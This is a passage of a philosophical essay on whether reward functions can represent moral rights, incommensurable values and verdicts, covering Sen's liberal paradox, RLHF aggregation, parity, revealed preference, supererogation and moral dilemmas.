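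### The liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) had already found a deeper problem for anyone who wants to rank outcomes in a way that respects rights. His example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In outcome P only the prude reads the book, in L only the lewd man does, and in N nobody does.

The prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most enjoy making the prude read it, and would rather read it himself than see it wasted. So, from best to worst:

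prude: N, P, L

lewd man: P, L, N

N and P differ only in whether the prude reads. If that is his own business, his preference should settle it, so N is better than P. N and L differ only in whether the lewd man reads, so by the same reasoning L is better than N. And both men prefer P to L. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome that everyone prefers is better, so P is better than L. Together these give

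N > P > L > N.

Suppose a librarian decides who gets the book by giving each outcome a number. N would need a higher number than P, P a higher number than L, and L a higher number than N, which is impossible. A reward function requires transitivity, but the conflict doesn't depend on it. If all three outcomes are possible, the prude's right rules out P, the lewd man's right rules out N, and unanimity rules out L, so nothing is left to choose.

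The trouble in this example comes from combining rights with the Pareto principle. Without that principle, the librarian could rank L above N and N above P, with numbers such as 2, 1 and 0. But the lewd man would then read the book, although both men would prefer the prude to read it.

The two men could agree that the prude alone will read the book, as they do in a version of the story quoted in *Lewd and Prude* (2009). In Hohfeld's terms, each uses a power to waive his claim over his own reading, and the cycle disappears because their rights no longer rule anything out. It is less clear that the deal would last, because once the lewd man has given up the book, the prude would rather leave it unread, and somebody would have to check what he reads in private to hold him to the deal. The conflict also remains if the men never make a deal.

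Pétron and Saari, in *Negative externalities and Sen's liberalism theorem*, suggest that Sen's cycles show where one person's choices burden others. They consider letting people decide a matter only if their choice doesn't impose a serious burden on anyone else. That would restore consistency, but a strong enough dislike of what someone else reads might then count as a burden. The right to read would then give the least protection when others object most strongly, which is when people most need it.

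### Rights without a ranking

Nozick rejects the assumption that a right ranks outcomes. He argues, in a passage that Mezzetti quotes, that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world. Any ranking of outcomes then applies only to what remains open. If the prude chooses not to read the book and the lewd man chooses to read it, the librarian has no decision to make.

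In an MDP, the nearest equivalent is to leave certain actions out of the librarian's list, so that the librarian can't assign anyone's reading. The right is then part of the model but not the reward function. But this represents a world in which nobody can violate the right, and in reality people do violate rights.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) developed Nozick's idea with the help of game theory. A game form lists what each person can do and what outcome follows from each combination of acts, without mentioning anyone's preferences. A right specifies which of these acts are permissible. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, set out the 1992 paper's example of two men, here called Sam and Tom. Each has a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Their preferences are:

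| Rank | Sam | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both white | Sam white, Tom blue |
| 2 | Both blue | Sam blue, Tom white |
| 3 | Sam white, Tom blue | Both white |
| 4 | Sam blue, Tom white | Both blue |

Neither man knows what the other prefers, and both are cautious, so each picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad. Sam's worst possible result is his third choice if he wears white and his fourth if he wears blue. The same is true for Tom, so both wear white. But Tom would have preferred to wear blue while Sam wore white, which differs from the actual outcome only in Tom's shirt. If his right means that society must reject whichever of these two outcomes he likes less, as in Sen's account, then society has violated his right. That seems wrong, because Tom chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

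If both men are hopeful instead of cautious, each picks the shirt that could lead to his favourite outcome, so Sam wears white and Tom wears blue. The outcome changes even though their preferences and rights stay the same. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that a rule that maps preferences to outcomes is unsuited to describing such rights.

These preferences produce a cycle even without the Pareto principle. Suppose each man's preference decides the ranking of any two outcomes that differ only in his own shirt. Then "both white" is better than "Sam blue, Tom white" because Sam prefers it, and "Sam blue, Tom white" is better than "both blue" because Tom prefers it. "Both blue" is better than "Sam white, Tom blue" because Sam prefers it, and "Sam white, Tom blue" is better than "both white" because Tom prefers it. So the librarian's solution of dropping the Pareto principle doesn't always make a ranking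 possible. Allan Gibbard described this kind of conflict between rights in 1974.

### What a person would have done

Game forms have their own difficulties. An employee has the right to practise either Hinduism or Islam, and an employer must not fire the employee for the choice. Pattanaik and Xu point out that this right doesn't forbid firing as such. The employer may fire the employee regardless of religion, or keep the employee regardless of religion, but may not adopt the strategy of firing the employee only if they practise Hinduism, or only if they practise Islam.

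This has the same structure as the norm about the official and the two claimants, so any reward function that makes both permissible policies optimal makes the forbidden ones optimal too. Recording the official's first decision in the state solved that problem. It won't work here, because the employee practises only one religion, and the record will never show what the employer would have done if the employee had practised the other.

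We could describe the act as "firing someone for being a Hindu" and penalise that. Pattanaik and Xu accept that this avoids the problem, but only by including the employer's motive in the description of the act. An observer who sees one dismissal can't tell whether the employee was fired for being a Hindu.

In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a new law gives women the right to leave home without an escort. A husband intends to punish his wife if she does so, but she knows this and stays at home, so there is no visible violation. Staying at home is worth 100 to her, and going out and being punished is worth 10. If going out without being punished would be worth only 40, she would have stayed at home anyway, and they don't think her husband has actually violated her right, although they find his intention troubling. If it would be worth 120, only the threat keeps her at home, and they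 think he has violated her right, even though she stays in and he does nothing in both cases.

A standard Markov decision process (MDP) with the husband as the agent does not naturally represent this threat. The next state depends on the current state and what he does, not on what he would do in a state that never arises. The state could include his wife's preferences and her beliefs about his intentions, but someone who saw only the couple's behaviour would still not know whether to count a violation.

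### Where the permissions come from

In 1992, Sen replied to the view of rights as game forms. His main point, which Suzumura and Yoshihara quote in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (2008), is that somebody has to decide which acts the game form will permit, and that explaining this decision connects rights with outcomes again.

Their example is a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The railway company could allow the smoker to smoke and the non-smoker to leave, or it could require the smoker to get the non-smoker's permission. The smoker most wants to smoke alone, and the non-smoker most wants clean air without having to move. Under the first rule, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. Under the second, the non-smoker refuses permission and nobody smokes. Both rules are valid game forms, and a company choosing between them has to consider, among other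 things, how smoke affects people.

Sen's reply seems right about where many rights come from, but it doesn't show that each right is itself a ranking of outcomes. The company can choose the second rule because clean air matters, and the non-smoker can then give permission on a day when the smoke does harm. In Suzumura and Yoshihara's model, people rank combinations of an outcome and the rules that produced it, society uses these rankings to choose the rules, and individuals then act as they like within those rules. They prove that, under certain conditions, a democratic procedure can choose liberal rules. A numerical ranking might therefore help a legislator decide which rights people should have, even if it can't represent what those rights permit.

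Game forms don't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle either, as Suzumura and Yoshihara acknowledge. If the prude and the lewd man each decide only about their own reading, the lewd man reads the book, but both would prefer the prude to read it instead.

### Training on human feedback

Sen's liberal paradox applies directly to reward functions that engineers fit to many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs, and engineers fit a reward function to the comparisons and use it to train the model. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) argues from the paradox that no democratic version of this process can respect everyone's private ethical preferences, and that aligning one model with all its users is therefore impossible. He recommends that developers align models with particular groups of users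 and disclose how they combine people's judgements.

In his example, two people rank three statements that a model could make about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that it is hard to classify. Person A ranks them "hard to classify", "fascist", "not fascist". Person B ranks them "not fascist", "hard to classify", "fascist". A's right makes "hard to classify" better than "fascist", and B's right makes "not fascist" better than "hard to classify". Together, these give a consistent ranking with "not fascist" at the top, rather than a cycle. The Pareto principle adds nothing that conflicts with this ranking, because the two people disagree about "fascist" and "not fascist".

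The example can be repaired by changing B's ranking to "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "hard to classify" last. Both people would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", which would complete the cycle. A fitted reward function gives each statement a number, so it would have to go against A's right, B's right or their shared preference.

Mishra's conclusion is still too strong. Sen's theorem shows only that every rule for combining preferences fails for some possible set of preferences, which may not be the set people actually have. Also, unlike the colour of one's own walls, a shared model's output about a political party is probably not anyone's private business. The argument works better when a single user receives the answers, as in Mishra's example of a student who does not want to encounter racist language from a classroom assistant.

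*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) suggests getting around impossibility theorems of this kind by letting the combined ranking depend on outside considerations as well as on how individuals rank the options. This may help with Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which Mishra also applies to RLHF. That theorem shows that no non-dictatorial way of combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions. Outside considerations don't help with the prude and the lewd man, because their two rights and their shared preference already exclude all three outcomes. Further information can't make any of those outcomes acceptable unless somebody gives up a right or we drop the Pareto principle.

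*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which cites Mishra, lists personalisation among the alternatives to a single reward function fitted to everyone's pooled judgements. If each user controls only the answers they receive, nobody has to rank all the users' answers together. This is close to Nozick's solution and has the same drawback. Two users who each care about what the other reads may end up with one pair of answers when both would have preferred a different pair.

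## Can one number represent values that have no common measure?

Sen's prude and lewd man each have a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when a librarian combines the two. But one person's values may also fail to form a ranking. Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses, is someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, which seems true of these careers.

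Incommensurability differs from lexical priority, which ranks every pair of options. It also requires more than being unable to say how much better one option is, since someone can think porridge is a better breakfast than cereal without having a unit for measuring breakfasts.

### The small-improvement argument

A slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than it was. If the legal and musical careers had been equally good, the raise would also make the legal career better than the musical one. But a small raise doesn't seem to settle whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist, so the two careers were not equally good.

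Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974, Raz applied it to values in 1986, and Ruth Chang later named it the "small improvement argument".

If the argument is sound, no assignment of real numbers can be right. Suppose u gives each option a number, and one option is better than another exactly when its number is higher. Neither A nor B is better, so neither number is higher, and

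u(A) = u(B).

A+ is better than A, so

u(A+) > u(A) = u(B).

That makes A+ better than B, which we denied. The proof uses only the order of the numbers, not their size. Rabinowicz points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that we can't even give each option a position in a ranking.

A weaker requirement is that a better option must have a higher number, though a higher number need not mean a better option. Assigning 0 to A, 1 to B and 2 to A+ meets this requirement, and an agent that maximises these numbers never takes a worse option when a better one is available. But the numbers are misleading if we read them as moral verdicts. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to join the Free French Forces. If these options are incommensurable, presumably either is permissible. Yet a reward function that ranks leaving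 above staying, read as a moral verdict, implies that staying is wrong.

### Four explanations

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) describes three common explanations of such cases and adds a fourth, parity. The four explanations have different consequences for reward functions.

| Explanation | Is one career better, or are they equally good? | Is there a correct reward function? |
|---|---|---|
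| Ignorance | Yes, but we can't tell which | Yes, but we don't know it |
| Incomparability | No, and their values don't compare in any other way | No |
| Parity | No, but their values compare in a fourth way | No |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which | One for each way of making "better" precise |

If ignorance is the explanation, a small rise in salary doesn't settle which career is better because we are unsure about a much larger difference between them. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue from language that one career must be better unless the two are equally good. They hold that every comparative expression follows the same rule: of any two things it applies to, one is at least as tall, as red or as good as the other. Some of their arguments assume that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense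 of value incomparability*, reply to those arguments and defend the possibility of incomparable values.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain why someone would hesitate between A+ and B. Expected values are also numbers, so if A and B have equal expected values for her, the higher salary gives A+ a higher expected value than B. She should then choose A+ however unsure she is. A defender of the ignorance explanation has to add that she doesn't know her own expected values precisely either.

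Raz thinks that the careers are incomparable, and that some relationships even depend on refusing to compare. People are typically indignant when offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz takes this indignation to express a belief that companionship and money can't be compared. He doesn't think it means that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. In his view, a person who doesn't believe the two are incomparable isn't capable of this kind of companionship. A reward function that put a price on the month would therefore leave out part of what it is to be married. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

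Chang argues for parity by comparing Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are not equal, some fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

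This resembles the ancient argument that a single grain is a heap, because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's series works only because "comparable with" is vague. *Parity and Comparability* objects to the assumption about small differences. Even if Chang is right, parity does not solve the reward function's problem. A and B would be on a par, and so would A+ and B, but A+ would still be better than A, so the proof above still holds. Chang herself doubts that standard utility functions could adequately model such preferences.

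Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, compares "better than" with "redder than". Some purples are neither clearly redder than a given orange nor clearly not redder. We could make "redder" precise in many ways, which he calls sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Likewise, staying may be better for Sartre's student on some sharpenings of "better" and leaving on others. It is then definitely true that either one option is better or the two are equally good, but none of these possibilities is definitely true by itself.

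Broome supports this view by considering many versions of the student's journey, from nearly hopeless to nearly safe. As the journey gets safer, the case for leaving seems to grow stronger. Vagueness explains why, since leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. But if there is a range of journeys for which leaving is definitely neither better nor worse than staying, nor equally good, then leaving stands in the same relation to staying throughout that range, and it is harder to explain how the case for leaving grows.

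Broome accepts that this evidence is inconclusive. He also no longer treats as universal a principle he once relied on: if Y is definitely not better than X, and it is not definite that X is no better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y. Luke Elson's counterexample is a tourist who thinks all large countries are equally good to visit, and all other countries are equally good but worse. France is a borderline case of a large country, and Ireland is definitely not large. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would make France definitely large. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends Broome's conclusion without the principle.

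### What choices show

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains why economists like to assume complete preferences. If a person's preferences are complete, she considers the option she picks from a pair at least as good as the other. Without that assumption, we may learn much less from her choice, because she may have to pick one even if she can't compare them.

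Suppose, unrealistically for careers, that someone chooses many times from each pair, and does so like the partly random agent of the identifiability theorems, with λ = 1. The difference in reward between two options is then the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first over the second. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this kind of partly random choice "Boltzmann rationality" and describe it as the most common model of imperfect choice in AI alignment.

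| Pair | How often she chooses the first | Implied difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or B | 50% | 0 |
| B or A | 50% | 0 |
| A+ or A | 95% | log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 |

If each option has one reward, whatever the alternative, the first two differences must add up to the third:

r(A+) − r(A) = [r(A+) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(A)].

But 0 + 0 is not 2.94, so no reward function fits.

A computer can still find the closest reward function, which minimises the sum of the squared errors in the three differences. It gives A+ a reward of 0.98, B 0 and A −0.98. With these rewards, the predicted probability that she chooses A+ over A is 88%, and it is 73% for both A+ over B and B over A. She has no preference between B and either of the others, but an agent that maximised the fitted rewards would always choose A+ over B and B over A.

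Any one or two of the three pairs fit some reward function perfectly, so the problem appears only when all three are in the data. For example, someone who observed only the second and third pairs would conclude that A and B have the same reward and that A+ has 2.94 more. They would then predict that she chooses A+ over B 95% of the time, but she does so half the time.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, reject the common belief among economists that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. Suppose that, apart from the occasional mistakes, she never takes A when A+ is available. She may take A+ or B when all three options are available, but she may take A when only A and B are. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual test of consistent choice. Under that axiom, if she may take A when B is available, she may also take A from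 any set that contains it and from which she may take B.

Brown's dominance condition fails for the same reason. If we treat her choices as moral verdicts, B is right and A is wrong when all three options are available. Dominance then requires A to be wrong whenever B is available, but A is right when B is the only alternative. So a moral theory with these verdicts can't be consequentialized in Brown's sense.

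Eliaz and Ok replace the usual axiom with a weaker one. If she has been willing to take A instead of each option she chooses from a set, not just one of them, she must be willing to take A from that set too. She has been willing to take A instead of B but not instead of A+, so she may reject A. They also define indifference more strictly, so that a person is indifferent between two options only if she treats them alike in comparison with every third option. She isn't indifferent between A and B, because she prefers A+ to A but not to B.

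This definition needs a suitable third option. If nobody had thought of A+, the definition would classify her as indifferent between A and B. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that the strict definition places no further restriction on choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether the definition is correct.

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) applies the idea to people whose choices vary. In one example, a person splits her choices evenly between B and each of the other options but always takes A+ over A. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that she can't just be indifferent among her best options. Their test considers only whether she ever takes an option, not how often. In the table, she takes A over A+ one time in twenty, so she sometimes takes each option, and her choices are consistent with indifference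 under this test.

Another of their tests does use the frequencies. It checks whether her choices fit a complete ranking on which she usually takes the best option and sometimes tries a worse one. Her even splits between A and B, and between A+ and B, would put all three level. But if she takes A+ more often than A when all three are available, A+ must rank above A, so no complete ranking fits. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that passing such a test doesn't prove what caused the choices.

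Failing such a test doesn't prove that values are incommensurable either. Suppose someone has an exact scale, on which A is worth 0, B 0.6 and A+ 1.2, but notices only differences greater than 1. She will prefer A+ to A but won't be able to tell whether B is better or worse than either. Luce studied preferences of this kind. They come from a reward function, although the person can't read it accurately.

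We can rule out a threshold by improving the musical career as well. Let B+ be a slightly better version of B. Suppose she notices that A+ is better than A and that B+ is better than B, so both differences exceed the threshold δ. Then

[u(A+) − u(B)] + [u(B+) − u(A)] = [u(A+) − u(A)] + [u(B+) − u(B)] > 2δ,

and at least one of the differences on the left must also exceed δ. If she still can't choose between A+ and B, or between B+ and A, one scale with a fixed threshold doesn't explain her choices.

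In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) is more pessimistic about learning from behaviour. Suppose someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may simply prefer Lisbon, they may find the two incommensurable and pick Lisbon arbitrarily, or they may find the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. The choice is the same in all three cases, so Wang concludes that behaviour alone can't clearly separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

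That is right about a single choice but too strong about equality, because choices involving small improvements can show that a person is not indifferent. Repeated choices may also show that someone has made up their mind. Uncertainty is harder to identify, because a person who doesn't know which option is better can make the same choices as a person who thinks neither is.

Experimenters can learn more by not forcing people to choose exactly one option. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants could choose several. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some participants could put off choosing. Some of them failed to fit the standard model only because they deferred; their other choices were consistent. For most of these participants, transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour better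 than utility maximisation did. But people may also defer because they want more information. Wang doubts that most people could reliably use a separate "incommensurable" answer in a survey, because telling it apart from "equal" and "unsure" takes careful conceptual work.

### A set of reward functions

Several numbers may be able to represent values that one number cannot. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without the completeness condition. If preferences among gambles meet the other conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

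Suppose each option open to Sartre's student has a score for his mother's welfare and a score for the liberation of France. Suppose also that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on his mother's welfare is reasonable, with the remaining weight on the liberation of France.

| Option | Mother | France | Value if her weight is 0.4 | Value if her weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
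| Stay, with slightly more help for her | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Leave | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The extra help makes staying better than before at both weights, but neither version of staying beats leaving at both. If the score for his mother rose above 10.5, staying would be better than leaving at every reasonable weight.

The set does not settle which explanation of incommensurability is correct. Broome could treat each weight as a sharpening of "better". Others could treat each as a permissible way to weigh the two values, with no fact about which is correct. Indecision can also come from beliefs, for example if the student has no precise idea how likely he is to reach Britain. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separately represents indecision about what matters with a set of utility functions and indecision about what will happen with a set of probabilities.

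More than one set of functions fits the student's preferences. Adding a function with a weight of 0.5 doesn't change them, because an option that is better at both 0.4 and 0.6 is also better at 0.5. His preferences could come from two ways of weighing the values or from infinitely many in between.

A set of functions also takes sides in a dispute about risk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Caspar Hare. Let A be staying, B leaving, and A+ and B+ slightly better versions of each. A fair coin decides what the student gets:

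| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ |
| Y | B | A |

If the coin lands heads, X gives A+ and Y gives B, and neither is better. The same is true of B+ and A if it lands tails. So one might think that X isn't better than Y. But on every function in the set,

½u(A+) + ½u(B+) > ½u(A) + ½u(B),

so X is better. This seems the more sensible verdict, since X offers the same chances of staying and leaving, with an improvement either way. Still, someone who accepts it has to admit that a gamble can be better even though its result will not be better however the coin lands.

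Wang proposes a similar design for artificial agents. The agent would have several reward models with slightly different weights, and would prefer an option only if all of them ranked it highest. If the models ranked different options highest, the agent would treat the choice as hard. The weights have to stay within a reasonable range. Pareto optimisation, a common engineering method, uses no weights. It discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Wang points out that this method can't distinguish a hard choice from a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect.

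Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to represent gaps in people's preferences, such as when someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A system that filled the gap with a number might steer people towards one kind of life before they had formed a preference for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade off their values.

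The alternatives they list include several rewards for each outcome and utilities in the form of intervals. Intervals are less promising. If one option is better than another only when its whole interval is higher, the two small improvements that ruled out a threshold are a problem here too, because if A+ lies wholly above A and B+ lies wholly above B, then either A+ lies wholly above B or B+ lies wholly above A. Chang proves in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that an interval representation is incompatible with parity.

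In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that an agent with several reward functions must weight them after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person when it has to act, and regards arbitrary picking as giving up on alignment with human values. But if two options really are incommensurable, picking either may be consistent with those values. Sen holds that a choice is justified if no available option is better. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often unfitting for a decision like the student's, which calls for deliberation.

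### Can gaps in preferences be exploited?

Defenders of completeness reply that a person with such gaps can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone has A+, the legal career with the higher salary. She trades A+ for B because B is not worse, then trades B for A because A is not worse than B. But A is worse than A+, so she would pay a small fee to get A+ back. She would then be where she began but poorer, and could repeat the same trades. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of this argument, and then uses completeness to derive the other conditions of expected utility theory.

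The argument shows only that she is permitted to accept each trade. Elliott Thornley replies that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse this reply. After giving up A+ for B, she refuses A. She can still take B, and her preferences still have gaps. Petersen states this policy as a formal rule and argues that an agent who follows it can't be exploited in this way.

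But her choices now depend on the past. Someone who has had B from the start may trade it for A, while someone who gave up A+ to get B may not, although both face the same two options. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Reward functions involve a similar assumption, so a designer who wanted an agent to follow Thornley's rule would have to record in the state what the agent had already turned down.

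It doesn't seem irrational for the past to matter here. Broome points out that someone who chooses law over music also chooses it over any less successful career in music. She is free to change her mind later and take the worse musical career, but her position is puzzling if she still endorses both decisions. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that careers reward commitment, so a person who kept switching would lose much of what made either career worth choosing.

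The student could also avoid exploitation by settling on one weight and keeping to it. At a weight of 0.45 for his mother's welfare, leaving is worth 5.75, staying 5.25 and the improved version of staying about 5.48. No series of free trades could then leave him worse off. Chang thinks a person can create a reason by committing to one of two options that are on a par, and settling on a weight might be such a commitment. But a student with the same values could have settled on 0.55 and stayed with his mother.

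## Do choices carry the same information as verdicts?

When Sartre's student leaves for Britain, an observer learns what he did, but not whether he thinks staying would have been wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from acts like his, whereas a moral philosopher starts from verdicts. The identifiability theorems therefore apply to ethics only to the extent that acts can replace verdicts as evidence. Acts can't fully replace verdicts, because people can express distinctions in verdicts that no act shows, and because people sometimes do what they think is wrong.

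### More than duty demands

Fire has trapped two people in a house. A passer-by can walk on, call the fire brigade and wait outside, or go in to help. Many people would say that walking on is wrong, calling is enough, and going in is better still but not required. Philosophers call an act that goes beyond duty supererogatory.

These verdicts sort the acts into three groups, but under a reward function an act is either optimal or not. If going in has the highest return, someone who only calls does wrong. If calling has the highest return, perhaps because the reward function counts the danger to the passer-by, going in is wrong. If the two returns are equal, both acts are permitted, but going in is no better than calling.

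One could use the size of the return instead, and permit every act above some minimum. Suppose the acts have the following values, where the cost is the danger to the passer-by and the last column subtracts it from the moral value:

| Act | Moral value | Cost to the passer-by | Value all things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call the fire brigade | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Go in and bring out one person | 8 | 6 | 2 |
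| Go in and bring out both | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With a minimum moral value of 5, calling and going in are both permitted, and going in ranks higher. But this rule also permits the passer-by to go in and bring out only one person when they could have brought out both at no extra risk. That seems wrong, even though staying outside would not have been wrong. Joe Horton discusses cases of this kind in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017).

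Portmore has proposed a rule that handles the case better. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher both morally and all things considered. Walking on is wrong because calling is better on both rankings. Calling is permissible because going in is better only morally. Bringing out one person is wrong because bringing out two is better on both rankings. If the danger shrank until it counted only 1 against going in, bringing out both people would be worth 10 morally and 9 all things considered, and calling would no longer be permissible, which also seems right.

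No single ranking gives these verdicts. If the passer-by could reach only one of the two people, going in for that person and calling would both be permissible. If both people were within reach, bringing out only one would be wrong, but calling would still be permissible, which violates Brown's dominance condition.

Behaviour suggests a very different ranking. Suppose that 100 passers-by face this choice, and 89 call, 10 walk on and 1 goes in and brings out both people. An observer who treats them all as one partly random agent, with λ = 1, infers that calling has a higher reward than going in by log 89, or about 4.5, and that walking on has a higher reward than going in by log 10, or about 2.3. The model treats rare acts as mistakes, so it assigns the lowest reward to the heroic act. Yet the ten who walked on, if asked for a verdict, might well say that they should have called and that the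 person who went in was a hero.

### Right and good

The rescue case involves two families of moral terms. Deontic terms, such as "right", "wrong", "required" and "permitted", concern what an agent may or must do. Evaluative terms include "good", "bad" and "better". Knoks and Slavkovik take from the philosopher Selim Berker a list of five differences between the families.

Unlike rightness, goodness comes in degrees. An act can also be neither good nor bad, whereas every act is either right or wrong, because "wrong" just means "not right". The deontic terms "required" and "permitted" are duals, meaning that an act is required exactly when omitting it is not permitted. "Good" and "bad" are not duals, since it wouldn't be bad not to scratch your ear, but that doesn't make scratching it good.

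The fifth difference concerns alternatives. In Knoks and Slavkovik's table, goodness depends on the alternatives and rightness does not, but the opposite seems more plausible. If a passer-by rescues one of two people from a fire, the rescue is good whatever else was possible, and it is wrong only if the passer-by could just as easily have rescued both.

A reward function seems able to represent both families, since rewards come in degrees and optimality doesn't. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest calling an act good if its reward is positive, bad if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. An act can then be bad in itself but still right if it belongs to an optimal policy. A painful vaccination might be an example.

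However, behaviour doesn't determine where zero is on the reward scale. Under the aid worker's reward A, delivering the food is good and abandoning the trip is neutral. Under reward B, which fits the same behaviour, delivering is neutral and abandoning is bad. So behaviour can show that one act is better than another, but not whether the better act is good or merely not bad. People often make this distinction in verdicts, for example when they say that giving to a beggar is kind but not giving isn't cruel.

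Knoks and Slavkovik also find it strange that a reward function lets an act be good in only one respect. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy, and going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy, yet a reward function gives each a single number. They raise the same objection when the reward stands for moral value. A reward of 7 could come from a benefit of 10 and a broken promise worth −3, or from a benefit of 7 and nothing else. If the agent broke a promise, they have something to apologise for, even though the act was right. Someone giving a verdict can record this by saying that the act was right overall but wronged the friend who was left waiting.

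People also judge the reasons for an act. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. Another person makes the same donation because people are dying, and receives the same reward. But only the second donor "gets things right", a phrase Knoks and Slavkovik borrow from McHugh and Way.

### When every option is wrong

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Some philosophers think that whatever she does is wrong. If they are right, she faces a moral dilemma in the strict sense, and a reward function cannot represent such a dilemma directly.

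One way to consequentialize a dilemma is to add a minimum, so that an act is right only if it is optimal and its return is above the minimum. Suppose that losing one child is worth −100, losing both is worth −200, and the minimum is −50. Every option is then wrong. But this rule also turns bad luck into a dilemma. A surgeon who can save only three of ten earthquake victims, and does so, has done nothing wrong, even if the return is below the minimum. Nor could any observer infer the minimum from the mother's choices, because adding 100 to the return of each of her options would lift the best of them above the minimum without changing her behaviour.

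Suppose an act is right only if it is at least as good as every alternative. If someone can save only one of two children, and saving one is incommensurable with saving the other, then neither act is at least as good as the other, so neither is right. But by the same reasoning, someone who has to choose between incommensurable careers, such as lawyer and clarinettist, does wrong whichever they choose.

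In "Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas" (2020), Jussi Suikkanen describes five versions of consequentialism that allow dilemmas. He argues that each one either finds dilemmas where intuitively there are none or relies on unsupported assumptions. So dilemmas can be described in terms of outcomes, but this seems to require knowing beforehand which cases are dilemmas.

The mother's behaviour afterwards would not settle whether she thinks she did wrong, even if she felt guilty for the rest of her life. People also apologise and feel bad when they break a promise to a friend to save a drowning child, and hardly anyone thinks they ought to have kept the promise. To find out whether the mother thinks every option was wrong, or only that every option was terrible, someone would have to ask her.

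### Commitment and belief

Economists have often hoped to do without such questions. The doctrine of revealed preference holds that preferences can be inferred from choices, or that they simply are patterns of choice. Amartya Sen attacked the doctrine in "Rational Fools" (1977). He distinguished sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where a person chooses an act they believe is worse for them than another available act. A person who tries to stop torture acts from sympathy if the thought of it sickens them, and from commitment if it doesn't upset them personally but they think it is wrong.

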